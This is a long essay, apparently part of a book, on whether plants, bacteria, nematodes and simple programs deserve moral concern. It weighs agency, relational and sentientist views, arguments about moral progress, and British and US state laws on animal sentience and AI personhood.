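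Philosophers who base animal ethics on agency have usually added sentience as a condition. In *Fellow Creatures*, Christine Korsgaard extends Kant's ethics to animals that pursue their own good, but only if they have pleasant or painful experiences. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Justice for Animals* that wrongfully thwarting an animal's striving is unjust, and she also limits this to sentient animals. Godfrey-Smith doubts that this limit follows from their accounts of agency. In a 2019 study, evening primroses made their nectar sweeter within three minutes of being exposed to a recording of a flying bee, but they didn't respond to higher-pitched sounds. The plant was tracking its surroundings and acting for its own good, presumably without feeling anything. Nussbaum contrasts felt aversion with jumping away mechanically, but Godfrey-Smith objects that many responses are neither.

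If agency is enough for moral standing, the primrose study should raise our concern for plants, even if it provides no evidence about sentience. A bacterium that swims towards food would already matter a little morally. Evidence that its movements didn't respond to its needs would lower our concern, but evidence that it felt nothing would not.

For programs, the best evidence is usually the code. Tomasik describes a program that picks the action with the highest stored value, then rewrites it to call a function named "ImagineTakingAction" for each option. The program now appears to imagine the future before it acts, but the function only looks up the same stored value. Anyone who cared about the program because it seemed to plan should care less after reading the function. If the function had worked out the consequences of each action, they might care more.

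Sentientists can accept all this evidence about agency and deny that agency matters on its own. Godfrey-Smith does, though he thinks it matters a great deal in complex beings who also feel. Respect for people's choices makes sense as a way of organizing human social life, and he thinks the reasons for it weaken when the agent is a plant. He concedes that it is slightly unsystematic for agency to matter so much in one case and not at all in another. Someone who wants a tidier theory could reasonably give the primrose some concern.

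### Having a relationship

Mark Coeckelbergh, in *Growing Moral Relations* (2012), and David Gunkel, in *Robot Rights* (2018), reject the idea that we should find out what properties a thing has before deciding how to treat it. Nobody can check directly whether another being is conscious, and people have never agreed on which properties count. Coeckelbergh argues that moral status develops within the relations and ways of life that people share with other beings. Gunkel draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that we have to respond to others before we know what they are.

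Neither view offers a formula, so it isn't always clear what a given discovery should change. But on views like these, it seems relevant that a village has tended a tree for generations, or that a lonely man talks to the same program every night. If the villagers forget the tree, or the man stops using the program, the grounds for concern may weaken. Finding that the program had no inner states would not directly change those grounds, though it might change how the man felt about it. Most bacteria would get very little concern, since nobody encounters them as individuals. Discovering how much we depend on the bacteria in our gut might change that a little.

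These views also differ on how to describe someone who names her robot vacuum cleaner and starts to feel sorry for it. A sentientist would say that her values have drifted, unless she has learned something that suggests the machine can feel. On a relational view, living with the machine might itself have given her a reason to care about it.

Sentientists reply that a being can suffer whether or not anyone has a relationship with it. An octopus that no human ever meets can still be in pain. People have also often had terrible relationships with those they mistreated, and companies can design products that people become attached to. Relational theorists can answer that we can criticize relationships too, and that people have often used supposed differences in properties to exclude others. Both answers are fair, but anyone who says a relationship is bad for the octopus probably has to mention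 what that relationship is like for it.

### Discovering limits and deciding boundaries

Godfrey-Smith says that we discover the limits of sentience but decide on the boundaries of moral consideration. We can decide more or less reasonably, but nature doesn't contain a moral boundary for us to adopt. He endorses something like the principle that all and only sentient beings have interests worthy of consideration, but says that nothing forces people to accept it.

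When Godfrey-Smith gave this argument as a lecture, the philosopher Selim Berker pointed out that worthiness of consideration comes in degrees. If sentience does too, people can apply the principle without finding an exact cutoff, by treating the interests of clearly sentient beings as more worthy. Godfrey-Smith adds that if scientists eventually divide what we call sentience into several properties, people might give each property a different kind of consideration, though they would still have to decide which kind.

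| What concern depends on | What could revise it | What would leave it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience, as a fact to discover | Evidence that a system feels, or doesn't | Evidence about life or goals that has no bearing on feeling |
| Sentience, as a loose cluster of processes | Finding out what a system does; a better argument about which processes matter | A search for a further fact beyond what it does |
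| Being alive | Evidence that something is alive, or isn't; evidence about what harms it | Evidence that a living thing feels nothing |
| Having goals or desires | Evidence that a system really tracks, wants or plans things | Evidence that an agent feels nothing |
| Relationships | Changes in how people live with a system | Findings about its inner workings that don't affect the relationship |

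## Whether moral progress means caring about simpler systems

People have often been very wrong about who deserves moral consideration, and many of the mistakes we now regret involved leaving someone out. Some writers conclude from this record that we are probably still leaving someone out. Insects and worms are obvious candidates, and perhaps plants and bacteria are too.

### The argument from past exclusion

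The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most past societies wrongly denied moral concern to some beings.
2. Many people in those societies sincerely thought they were acting well.
3. We are in much the same position as they were.
4. So we are probably wrongly denying concern to some beings now.

People often support the first premise with the image of an expanding circle. The historian W. E. H. Lecky first described such a circle in 1869, and Peter Singer popularized the idea in 1981 (Anthis and Paez, 2021, *Moral circle expansion*). Lecky thought benevolence began with the family and spread to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all of humanity and finally animals. Singer argued that altruism started as help for relatives and that reasoning has since extended it much further.

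Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, defends the other two premises. He suspects that many crusaders, colonizers and slave owners were genuinely proud of what they did, though he admits he is not a historian. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and owned slaves. They had made progress, but they couldn't see how much was left to make. Williams accepts that some generation may eventually get everything right, but he expects that generation's parents to have got nearly everything right, and his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

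Sebo says people keep making two mistakes. They overestimate what a being needs in order to matter morally, as when philosophers required rationality, and they underestimate which beings meet the requirements, as when scientists thought only vertebrates could be sentient. Fifty years ago, he says, many experts believed only humans were sentient. They then accepted that other mammals are, then other vertebrates, and now many invertebrates. He sees very little reason to think ours is the first generation to include everyone it should.

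Doctors made the second mistake quite recently. In the interview *Jonathan Birch on the edge cases of sentience and why they matter*, Birch says that in the 1980s, doctors on both sides of the Atlantic apparently still commonly operated on newborn babies without anaesthetic. Jill Lawson, whose baby son had such an operation and died, led a public campaign against it. Meanwhile, scientists showed that these operations caused massive stress responses, which made babies less likely to survive and harmed their later development. The scientists were heavily attacked for this research, but doctors changed their practice. Birch thinks the surgeons had worried about the risks of anaesthesia, which was their job, and neglected the risks of operating without it.

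This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that some being feels nothing, and to look for evidence. It is a weaker reason to think that nematodes feel pain, because the case for pain in newborns drew on facts that have no parallel in worms. A newborn has a human brain and will soon be a child who can say what hurts, so there was a strong case for expecting pain before anyone measured a stress response.

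### What the argument leaves open

Williams's second argument doesn't depend on history. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people share responsibility. Suppose you are 95% confident that each of 15 current practices is not a catastrophe. If the 15 questions are independent, the chance that none of the practices is a catastrophe is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so it is more likely than not that at least one is.

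The chance of a catastrophe depends on how the possible mistakes are related. Some exclude each other, since we can't be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 excluded each other, the chance would rise from 54% to 75%. If they all depended on a single flaw in our thinking, so that we were wrong about all of them or none, it would be only 5%.

Neither argument shows which practice is wrong, as Williams himself says. The 54% comes from combining small doubts about particular practices, so it can't be a reason to increase those doubts. Suppose one of the 15 practices is killing bacteria, and you think there is a one in a million chance that this is a catastrophe. You would still have a 51% chance of being wrong about at least one practice, but that wouldn't make you any more likely to be wrong about bacteria.

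The historical argument could increase our doubt about how we treat a particular group, because it is outside evidence of how often people like us are wrong. But it gives us no way to divide that increase among fish, prisoners, future generations, insects and plants. Factory farming is also already a strong candidate for a present-day moral mistake. Anthis and Paez count more than 100 billion animals on factory farms, most of them chickens and fish, and the evidence that these animals are sentient is much stronger than the evidence for any worm. If our treatment of them is a catastrophe, the historical pattern has continued, even if no simpler creature feels anything.

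Williams gives a stranger example of something we might be missing. Each human brain might contain a second conscious mind in one hemisphere, which takes orders from the first and cannot complain. If so, there would be 300 million enslaved minds in the United States alone. The argument from past exclusion applies to these minds as well as it does to bacteria, so it provides little evidence about either.

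He also points out that extending moral concern too far can be catastrophic, as can not extending it far enough. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has tolerated about a million killings a year for decades. If neither fetuses nor animals matter morally, about a million women a year go through with accidental pregnancies, often seriously setting back their education or careers, presumably because their culture taught them that they should.

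### Gods, ancestors and rats on trial

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that modern ethics has excluded about as many beings as it has included, and that gods are the largest excluded group. In ancient Greece, a messenger could tell the legislature that he had met the god Pan on the road and that Pan had complained about the city neglecting his sacrifices. The legislature would listen respectfully and put things right. Sacred places and sacred animals have also lost much of their protection. Medieval courts put rats and insects on trial and sometimes acquitted them, but modern courts would not hold such trials.

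People also show much less concern for the dead than they once did. William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, largely so that people would pray for his soul. He provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers. Branwen quotes a passage by Richard Dawkins saying that the college now has one chaplain and says two prayers a year for its founder.

Branwen complains that people call it progress when the moral circle grows, but when it shrinks they say that the excluded beings never existed. *Whither Moral Progress?* raises a related worry. If we judge past societies by how much their morals differed from ours, and the differences have been getting smaller, morality will seem to have improved whichever direction it moved in.

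Some of these removals only correct factual mistakes. Branwen quotes C. S. Lewis, who said that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them. If they still thought their neighbours were killing people with powers from the devil, Lewis argued, they would still want the death penalty. Nobody calls a man humane for putting away his mousetraps when he believes there are no mice. Likewise, if Pan doesn't exist, ignoring him wrongs nobody.

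This is a good reply about gods but a less convincing one about the dead. William of Wykeham existed, we know what he wanted, and the college still has his endowment. Someone who thinks the Fellows may drop the prayers needs a moral argument as well as a factual one, perhaps that nobody can harm a person who no longer has experiences.

Lewis's point also applies when the circle grows. The cook who started stunning her crayfish had better information than before, but the same principles.

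The reply also creates a problem for the argument from past exclusion. If there are no gods, then people have spent thousands of years attributing wishes and feelings to things that had none, and those who killed children to please a god made a catastrophic mistake by including too much. Sebo thinks that wrongful exclusion has been more common than wrongful inclusion, and Anthis and Paez say that it has been far more common. Both claims are hard to establish if we count every spirit, statue and sacred river. They may still be right that exclusion has done more harm, since slavery was much worse than most offerings to gods.

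For the simplest systems, these mistaken inclusions may be the better precedent. A bacterium has no nervous system, like the rivers and trees that people treated as having minds, whereas the slaves and babies whom people wrongly excluded had human brains. Insects are harder to place because they have brains and do some of the things that make us think other animals feel pain.

### Progress by withdrawing concern

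Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, avoid defining progress as a growing circle. They start from changes that almost everyone counts as improvements, such as the abolition of slavery, and sort them into ten types:

1. People comply better with valid moral norms.
2. They gain better moral concepts, such as sexual harassment.
3. They understand the virtues better, for example by no longer thinking that honour requires violence.
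4. They have better moral motives, such as sympathy for strangers.
5. They reason better, for example by dropping arbitrary limits on who a rule protects.
6. They rightly stop condemning something, such as interracial marriage.
7. They rightly start condemning something, such as torture.
8. They understand better who has moral standing, and how much.
9. They understand better what morality is, for example that it involves giving reasons.
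10. They understand justice better, for example by recognising duties to future generations.

Buchanan and Powell think that giving moral standing to more beings may be the most important kind of moral progress, but not that it is always progress. They say people can also make progress by withdrawing standing from things that have no morally important interests of their own, at least when giving those things standing places unacceptable burdens on beings who do deserve concern. Their examples are sacred artefacts, organisms that are not sentient, and features of the landscape such as rivers and mountains.

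Moral progress can mean caring about fewer beings. In a hypothetical town, people believe that bacteria suffer, so they stop disinfecting their water, and children get sick. The townspeople then learn how bacteria work, decide that they had no good reason to think bacteria feel anything, and start disinfecting the water again, which is moral progress. Someone who felt guilty whenever she washed her hands would also be better off without the guilt, since she was condemning herself for something harmless.

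Moral progress is less clear when the concern harms no one, as when a man walks around daisies because he thinks they might feel his boots. If he stops after reading that the finding that pea plants can learn failed to replicate, he has responded well to evidence, but it would be a stretch to call this moral progress. He may not need to stop completely if he still thinks there is a small chance that daisies feel something.

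Buchanan and Powell's example of non-sentient organisms also assumes an answer to the dispute over whether being alive is enough for moral standing. A biocentrist such as Paul Taylor would say that the townspeople may be right to disinfect their water but are wrong to decide that bacteria don't matter. He would call their new view moral regress. The typology can't settle this disagreement, because people can't tell whether they understand moral standing better until they know what gives a being standing.

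Buchanan and Powell, like Birch, think that wrongly excluding a being will often do more harm than wrongly including one, though the town's mistake about bacteria shows this isn't always so.

They also distinguish progress from luck. If a natural change in the environment wiped out many deadly diseases, the world would be better, but nobody would have made moral progress. Moral progress in what they call the robust sense has to involve people using or improving their moral capacities, such as moral reasoning and sympathy. So if all insect farms closed because soya became cheaper, this might spare trillions of insects without being moral progress in the robust sense.

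### A gradient of concern and what surveys show

Anthis and Paez think that moral concern is more like a gradient than a circle that every being is either inside or outside. The gradient has several dimensions, such as physical distance, social distance and similarity to oneself, and it runs from wanting to harm someone to caring about them more than about oneself. A woman might therefore care more about a spider in her bathroom than about one in a forest, without having a view about whether spiders are in her circle.

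A gradient also makes it harder to say whether concern has grown overall. Anthis and Paez imagine a society that stops caring about a group of 1,000 individuals and starts caring about two other groups of 100 each. It cares about one more group than before but 800 fewer individuals. This problem becomes extreme with insects and bacteria. If we count individuals, a society could offset the exclusion of every human being by starting to care slightly about one common species of bacterium.

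What people say they care about can also differ from what they do. Anthis and Paez report a 2017 finding that about 87% of American adults believed farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do. Yet about 99% of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms, and the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian stayed at around 5 or 6% from 1999 to 2018. Anthis and Paez conclude that in some societies the circle people describe seems to be expanding, while the circle their choices imply has clearly narrowed. The claim of narrowing may be too strong, because the number of farmed animals can rise when there are more people and meat is cheaper, even if nobody cares less about each animal.

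For simpler beings, they cite a 2016 study by Crimston and colleagues, who developed a scale for measuring how far people's moral concern extends. Scores on the scale predicted whether people were willing to help others at a cost to themselves and their own group. People's concern was strongest at the top of this list and weakest at the bottom:

- family and friends
- members of their own group
- people they revere
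- stigmatised people
- members of other groups
- animals with high sentience
- the environment
- animals with low sentience
- plants
- villains

Concern for sentience can't fully explain this ranking. It would explain why plants and the simpler animals are near the bottom, but villains come last even though they are as sentient as anyone. The environment as a whole ranks above the simpler animals that live in it, even though it isn't obviously sentient. People seem to be responding to several things, including beauty, usefulness and whether someone deserves their help.

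The list has no category for computer programs. The study is also ten years old, and a single ranking can't show whether people's concern for insects or plants is rising. The vegetarian figures cover almost two decades, but they are about food and mostly involve vertebrates. They are a reason not to assume that people will change their behaviour when they come to believe that an animal can suffer.

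Even a clear upward trend in concern would not show that people were getting closer to the truth. Anthis and Paez describe research that links prejudice against animals with racism and with a general preference for hierarchy. If one general attitude affects how people feel about many groups, concern could spread from mammals to insects, which it might help, and then to plants, where it might be a mistake, without anyone learning anything about either.

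### Adopting our successors' views now

In *Future-proof ethics*, Holden Karnofsky wants an approach to ethics whose decisions will look better, after a lot of moral progress, than those our present intuitions recommend. He builds it from three parts. The first is to derive moral judgements from a few well-examined principles instead of judging every case by feel. The second is a minimal form of utilitarianism, on which enough small benefits can outweigh any harm. The third is sentientism, under which he would extend moral concern even to a reinforcement-learning program if it were sentient.

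This approach leads back to the problem of large numbers, since enough faint experiences in insects would outweigh any human interest. Karnofsky finds some of the conclusions uncomfortable and doesn't fully endorse the approach. In practice he compromises between it and common sense.

Karnofsky finds it encouraging that Jeremy Bentham, who held similar principles and died in 1832, supported equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery, the decriminalization of homosexual acts and better treatment of animals. That record is impressive, but we remember Bentham as far-sighted partly because we agree with him. A fair test would include everyone who derived surprising conclusions from a few simple principles. Karnofsky also has reservations about the record.

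An obvious objection is that future people might be worse than us. A commenter under *Future proof ethics* on the Effective Altruism Forum imagines a conservative Christian from several hundred years ago who might think today's society is very sinful. She would have no reason to adopt our morals just because they came later, and we would have no more reason to adopt those of a future society that tolerated things we find appalling. Karnofsky discusses this kind of objection in a follow-up, *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*. By progress he means something like the views people would reach after more thinking and learning, so he doesn't treat every later view as a better one.

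Suppose Nadia has a 2% credence that plants matter for their own sake, and a time traveller tells her that everyone in 2200 believes they do. How much she should change her mind depends on how she thinks people come to hold such beliefs. She thinks there is an 80% chance that people would believe it by 2200 if plants do matter, and a 40% chance that they would believe it even if plants don't, perhaps because of fashion or a love of gardens. The news is then twice as likely if plants matter, so her credence should rise to about 4%. If she trusted future people much more and lowered the second figure from 40% to 5%, her credence should rise to about 25%.

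Without a time traveller, Nadia has only her own forecast, and she can't raise her credence just because she expects future people to disagree with her. If the forecast gives her a good reason to change her mind, it should already have affected her credence, as with expected evidence about sentience. Branwen asks a similar question about moral progress in general, which is why people who know what progress is coming haven't already made it.

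Branwen suggests that a person might be ahead of her society because she is more intelligent or pays closer attention to trends than most people, or because she is young and not yet set in her ways. But if she expects her own views to be wrong in a particular direction, she should correct for it. She can also know what is right and fail to do it. Branwen's example is Thomas Jefferson, who saw that slavery was on its way out but kept his slaves.

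A prediction about future moral concern is therefore most useful when it includes the reason that might persuade people. If Nadia expects people to protect insects in 2200 because researchers will find that insects tend their wounds and seek out painkillers, she can look at the current evidence for those behaviors. If she predicts that people will protect plants but can't think of a good reason why they would, her prediction gives her little reason to start protecting plants herself.

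### Telling progress from drift

Suppose forecasters agree that in 2126 people will care strongly about their household robots, which are simple programs with expressive faces, and hardly at all about the farmed insects that supply most of their protein. Would either change be moral progress?

Karnofsky lists four things that can distort moral intuitions: convenience, fashion, repulsion at those who are different, and confusion about complicated situations. She can check whether any of these has distorted the forecast.

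She could start by asking how people's attitudes depend on what they know. People might care about the robots because they don't know that a sad face is just one of twelve settings. If they are concerned for the robots' feelings, and that concern would fade once they read the code, it is probably a mistake. Their indifference to insects might also depend on ignorance, for example if the farms never allowed researchers in. The surgeons who operated on babies changed their practice in response to evidence, which is a good sign that the change was progress.

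Next, she could check for consistency, using Godfrey-Smith's idea of parity. If people in 2126 dismiss insects for having small brains but protect crabs with brains of a similar size, they need to explain the difference. The same test can also give someone a reason to withdraw concern, for example from plants they care about only because the plants respond to damage.

Self-interest is another warning sign. People who eat insects every day have a motive to believe that insects feel nothing. By contrast, Anthis and Paez report that the British slave trade was highly profitable in the years before Parliament abolished it in 1807, and that abolition came mainly from a movement that appealed to morality. Such a change is harder to explain by self-interest. But a belief that requires sacrifice can still be false, since people have also given up a great deal for their gods. Moral concern can also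 serve someone's interests, since companies that sell robots would like their customers to love the robots.

Finally, she could ask whether the new views would survive criticism. Williams thinks that societies need ways for good ideas to spread and replace bad ones, and he doubts that ours has them. If people in 2126 have heard the best case for caring about insects, argued well, and still reject it, their view deserves more respect than if nobody was allowed to make the case. They should hear from people who find insects disgusting as well as from people who like them, since either feeling could keep someone from noticing that an argument is weak.

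As described, concern for the robots seems to depend on ignorance and marketing, and indifference to insects on convenience, so the forecast gives Nadia no reason to adopt either view now. If the forecast had been that people, after good experiments and open argument, would make real sacrifices to protect insects, she should probably have taken it seriously.

These tests are more useful for identifying bad changes than for proving that a change is good. A biocentrist and a sentientist could both pass all of them and still disagree about whether a society that stopped caring about bacteria had made progress.

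## Losing concern, and how to keep commitments open to correction

Suppose the laboratory manager's credence that the worms are sentient is 13.6%, and that anaesthetic would prevent harm ten times its cost if they are. She buys it, because it is worth buying at any credence above 10%. If the price doubles, that threshold rises to 20% and she stops. Nothing about the worms has changed, so she should start again if the price falls.

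Now suppose the new price annoys her so much that she decides worms are probably just machines, and her credence falls to 2%. A higher price can be a good reason to stop buying the anaesthetic, but it isn't evidence about what worms feel. Her mistake will also keep her from buying the anaesthetic again when the price comes back down, because at 2% it isn't worth even the old price.

### Why people stop caring

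Many countries forbid researchers to grow human embryos for more than 14 days. Birch thinks human fetuses become sentience candidates at the start of the second trimester, about three months into pregnancy. He argues that a much looser limit would be proportionate if its main goal were to prevent research on embryos that might be sentient. But many people support the limit for reasons that have little to do with sentience, such as the sanctity of human life, and evidence about sentience gives them no reason to loosen it. To judge whether withdrawing concern is justified, we need to know what the concern was based on.

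Britain once lost a legal commitment to animals more or less by accident. European Union law recognises animals as sentient beings, but according to WellBeing International, the complicated legislation for leaving the EU did not deal with this recognition. The omission was not a response to new evidence about animal sentience. People were dismayed, campaigners called on the government to correct it, and the government eventually produced the bill that became the 2022 Act. The commitment was restored because people noticed it was missing, and hardly anyone would notice if a commitment to nematodes were lost in the same way.

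People often have good and bad reasons for losing concern at the same time. An insect farmer who reads that larvae have an immature central complex may be right to think they are less likely to be sentient, but he also has an interest in believing this. One way to check for bias is to ask whether he would have accepted an equally good study with the opposite result. The influence of fashion is harder to spot, because someone who cared about bees for a year after watching a documentary may not remember having a reason to stop.

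### Threat as a cause of exclusion

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell explain much moral exclusion as a response to threat. They think evolution gave people a flexible tendency to exclude outsiders rather than a fixed hostility to them. When there are signs that outsiders carry disease, might attack or are competing for scarce resources, people tend to exclude them. In safer conditions, people can be more open. On this theory, concern should widen in secure and prosperous societies and narrow again when people feel threatened, even if the threat is imaginary. Propagandists take advantage of this when they describe a group as vermin or an infection.

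Hanno Sauer objects in *Butchering Benevolence* (2019) that this concedes too much to the pessimists whom Buchanan and Powell want to refute. The pessimists think our evolved psychology severely limits how far moral concern can spread. Sauer argues that if inclusion lasts only in good conditions, the pessimists are right about harsh conditions, where inclusion matters most. He suggests pursuing other kinds of moral progress that would secure the same gains, or building institutions that make our psychological limits irrelevant.

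Buchanan and Powell could reply that people can change the conditions they live in. But Sauer's suggestions seem especially useful for worms, since few people will ever sympathise with a worm, however safe and rich they are. If the anaesthetic is part of a laboratory's standard procedure, a technician can use it without feeling anything for the worms. A rule against wasting research animals could also spare many worms, even if no one is persuaded that they matter.

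The theory of threat only partly fits pests. People see mosquitoes and locusts as threats, and they are, whereas propagandists usually invent or exaggerate the danger from a human group. Someone can kill mosquitoes to prevent malaria without being mistaken about them, but she would be wrong to infer from the danger that they feel nothing or that it doesn't matter how they die.

Threat also can't explain why people ignore harmless creatures such as silkworms. People didn't care about the welfare of germs even before they learned from scientists that germs cause disease and began to fear them. Buchanan and Powell's theory is about when people include or exclude other people, who could be allies or enemies. A nematode is neither, and it is easy to ignore because it is tiny and has no face. The theory may still usefully predict that any new concern for insects would be fragile during an epidemic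 or a food shortage.

Small programs don't threaten anyone either, but legislators may group them with systems that seem more dangerous, or with natural features such as rivers. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (Tony Rost, The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes an example from Washington State. In November 2024, voters in Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights. Three months later, a state representative introduced a bill to deny legal status to nonhuman entities, including AI, and called it a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". If a sense of threat explains this bill, the threat came from environmental campaigners rather than from AI.

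### The British Act

Ministers can add invertebrates to the 2022 Act's list of animals but can't take any off it. According to the official notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act*, a minister may add a type of invertebrate if he or she considers it sentient. Neither section 5 nor the notes set a standard of evidence or a date for reviewing the list. Because the Act counts every animal that isn't a vertebrate as an invertebrate, the power covers nematodes but not plants, bacteria or computer programs.

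Being on the list gives a crab very little protection. The Animal Sentience Committee can report on whether the government has had "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm animals, and a minister then has three months to respond. Animal welfare doesn't have to take precedence over other aims, and the committee's recommendations must respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. Jowitt (2022), in *Some Thoughts on the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, points out that the committee can choose which policies to examine and that the Act doesn't define "due regard".

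Other laws have not been updated to match the list. Dods Political Intelligence's *Does Parliament know what an animal is?* notes that the law on animal research still leaves out decapods, and the slaughter regulations leave out both decapods and cephalopods. So although it would be hard to remove crabs from the list, a government could still neglect them.

### American laws on AI

Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, count bills in 12 US states since 2022 that would exclude AI from legal personhood or declare that it isn't conscious. Four have become law. A legal person can hold rights and duties, as a corporation does when it owns property or signs a contract.

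Idaho's law is the oldest. The governor signed it in March 2022 (LegiScan, *ID H0720*, 2022). The text in Counsel Stack's *Idaho Statutes § 5-346* denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. North Dakota followed in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023).

Utah's is the widest of the four. Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) lists eleven categories, including weather, plants, nonhuman animals and "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being". That last category presumably includes bacteria, so Utah has denied legal personhood to every minimal system discussed here. Tennessee legislators excluded AI, software and machines from the meaning of "person", and FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) shows that the companion bill became law in April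 2026.

None of these four texts mentions sentience, which is separate from legal personhood. Corporations are legal persons but feel nothing. The law can also protect animals without making them persons, as every state does by punishing cruelty to dogs. If a program turned out to be sentient, Utah could still pass a law to protect its welfare without calling it a person.

Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further by declaring AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". Its definition of AI covers any software that can simulate humanlike functions such as learning or problem solving, so it could include both a student's reinforcement-learning exercise and a complete software copy of a human brain. The bill also defines "emergent properties", meaning abilities that nobody programmed, but never uses the term again. That is odd, because such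 abilities are the ones that could provide good evidence of sentience.

| Measure | Effect | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, House Bill 720 | Denies personhood to AI, animals, environmental elements and objects | In force since 1 July 2022 |
| North Dakota | Bans legal personhood for AI | Law since April 2023 |
| Utah, House Bill 249 | Bars courts, the legislature and other bodies from recognising nonhuman legal persons in eleven categories | In force since 1 May 2024; court challenge pending in June 2026 |
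| Tennessee, Public Chapter 781 | Excludes AI, software and machines from "person" | Law since April 2026 |
| Ohio, House Bill 469 | Would declare AI nonsentient and deny it personhood | In a House committee in April 2026; the chair said in November that none of its AI bills was ready for a vote |
| Missouri, House Bill 1746 | Would declare AI nonsentient and make people liable for its harms | Passed one committee in February 2026; last known action a referral in March |
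| Oklahoma, House Bill 3546 | Would deny personhood to AI | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 but apparently did not become law |

Thad Claggett, the Ohio chair, also sponsored House Bill 469. News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* reports that his committee has eight AI bills, including one to prevent AI marriage, and that legislators have until mid-December to pass any. Missouri's dates come from LegiPlex's *Missouri House Bill HB1746* (2026). In Oklahoma, the sponsor, Cody Maynard, told High Plains Public Radio that he would look for ways to bring back some of his AI ideas (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026).

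Maynard argued that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), he worried that a company might blame a self-driving car's software for a crash instead of taking responsibility. This worry is reasonable, but a legislature can address it without deciding whether software is sentient. Ohio's bill has separate sections that make owners or users responsible for harm and prevent anyone from holding an AI system liable. Those sections would work just as well without the bill's declaration about sentience.

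Claggett also has a religious reason, since he believes only humans are made in the image of God. Alexander and Caviola quote him saying that AI systems will "forever and always be non-sentient". No finding about a program could change a view held for that reason, though a theological argument might.

None of the measures requires lawmakers to reconsider it when new evidence about sentience emerges. Legislatures can repeal their own laws, so Rost's claim that laws like these close the question permanently is too strong. Opponents are challenging Utah's law in court, but their case doesn't depend on whether AI or animals are sentient. Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional.

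He proposes that the law expire after ten years unless legislators renew it, or that a body such as the National Academies be able to trigger a mandatory review by finding that the science has materially changed. He cites Britain as a better model, saying that it set up a committee instead of legislating which species qualify. But Parliament did both, and the list in section 5 of its Act has no expiry date either.

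Rost also gives a reason to worry about closing a question even when the current answer is correct. In 1996, Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using its funding to promote gun control. Gun violence research remained legal, but he reports that its funding fell by 96% and stayed low for 24 years. The comparison is loose, because the state AI laws don't restrict research funding. But if officials treat AI sentience as settled, they may see little point in paying for research that could show otherwise.

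### Four ways to hold a commitment

Suppose a university promises to anaesthetise its nematodes. A good way of holding that commitment would lead the university to keep the promise if nematodes can suffer, even if its budget shrinks every year. It would also lead the university to drop the promise if nematodes feel nothing and the promise is slowing research on a drug for river blindness, a disease caused by a parasitic nematode.

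A completely fixed promise works well in the first future if people obey it, but fails in the second. A fixed refusal to count nematodes does the opposite. The Ohio declaration is a refusal of this kind, and it is very likely correct about small programs today. Its weakness is that it would also apply to programs that don't exist yet.

A fully revisable promise would end in the second future as soon as the evidence was good enough. In the first, the people who revise the promise may also be the ones who bear the burden of keeping it. Suppose a committee of nematode researchers reconsiders the worms' probability of sentience every year, and each year its members lower the odds by a fifth without any new finding. After ten years, their estimate has fallen from 13.6% to 1.7%. People who respond properly to evidence can't expect their credence to fall, so a steady decline without new studies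 is a sign that something has gone wrong.

A third way is to keep the principle fixed and revise its application, as Birch does. For example, he says that the point at which a fetus becomes a sentience candidate may move with new evidence, but should always follow the earliest scientifically credible estimate. This approach would let the university stop giving anaesthetic in the second future without abandoning its principle. But in the first future, the university could keep saying that it opposes gratuitous suffering while finding every precaution disproportionate.

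A fixed principle can also be the wrong one. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that Birch's choice of principle gives suffering priority over values such as autonomy or religious duty, even though he accepts that reasonable people hold those values. They suggest adding a duty not to gratuitously violate any reasonable ethical view. The panel might then consider biocentrism, if it counts as reasonable, but would also have many more conflicts to settle.

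The last way makes concern easier to extend than to withdraw. If concern could never be withdrawn, mistakes would accumulate. Suppose a species that feels nothing is reviewed every five years, and each review has a 5% chance of wrongly adding it to a protected list. After 20 reviews, there is a 64% chance that it is on the list. The British Act limits this problem by requiring both Houses of Parliament to approve each addition.

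In a milder version, the university would start giving anaesthetic above 10% and stop below 5%. Its worms would then keep the anaesthetic when their probability fell from 13.6% to 5.9%. Oddly, another university whose estimate had risen from 5% to 5.9% would give its worms nothing on the same evidence. Separate thresholds make sense if switching back and forth is expensive, or if the people asking to withdraw would save money by it, which makes their low estimates somewhat suspect. There is less reason for separate thresholds if independent scientists make the estimates.

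Birch's approach seems the best of the four, but it needs some of the last one's resistance to withdrawing concern. That resistance should apply to the procedure and not to the credence, which should follow the evidence equally in both directions.

### Citizens' panels

Under Birch's third principle, informed and inclusive democratic processes should apply the other two, with reviews held periodically and after significant new evidence. A new finding can prompt an early review, while periodic reviews can catch a change in values or a precaution that people have stopped taking.

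His main example is a panel of ordinary citizens who apply his four tests of proportionality. Suppose they are considering an anaesthetic for nematodes. They would first ask whether it is permissible in principle, which few people would dispute. They would then ask whether it is adequate. A drug that only paralyses a worm might fail this test, because it would stop the worm from moving without stopping whatever it feels. The third test is reasonable necessity, so they would ask whether something less burdensome would reduce the risk enough. Finally, they would check for consistency by comparing the proposal with what the laboratory does for fruit fly larvae.

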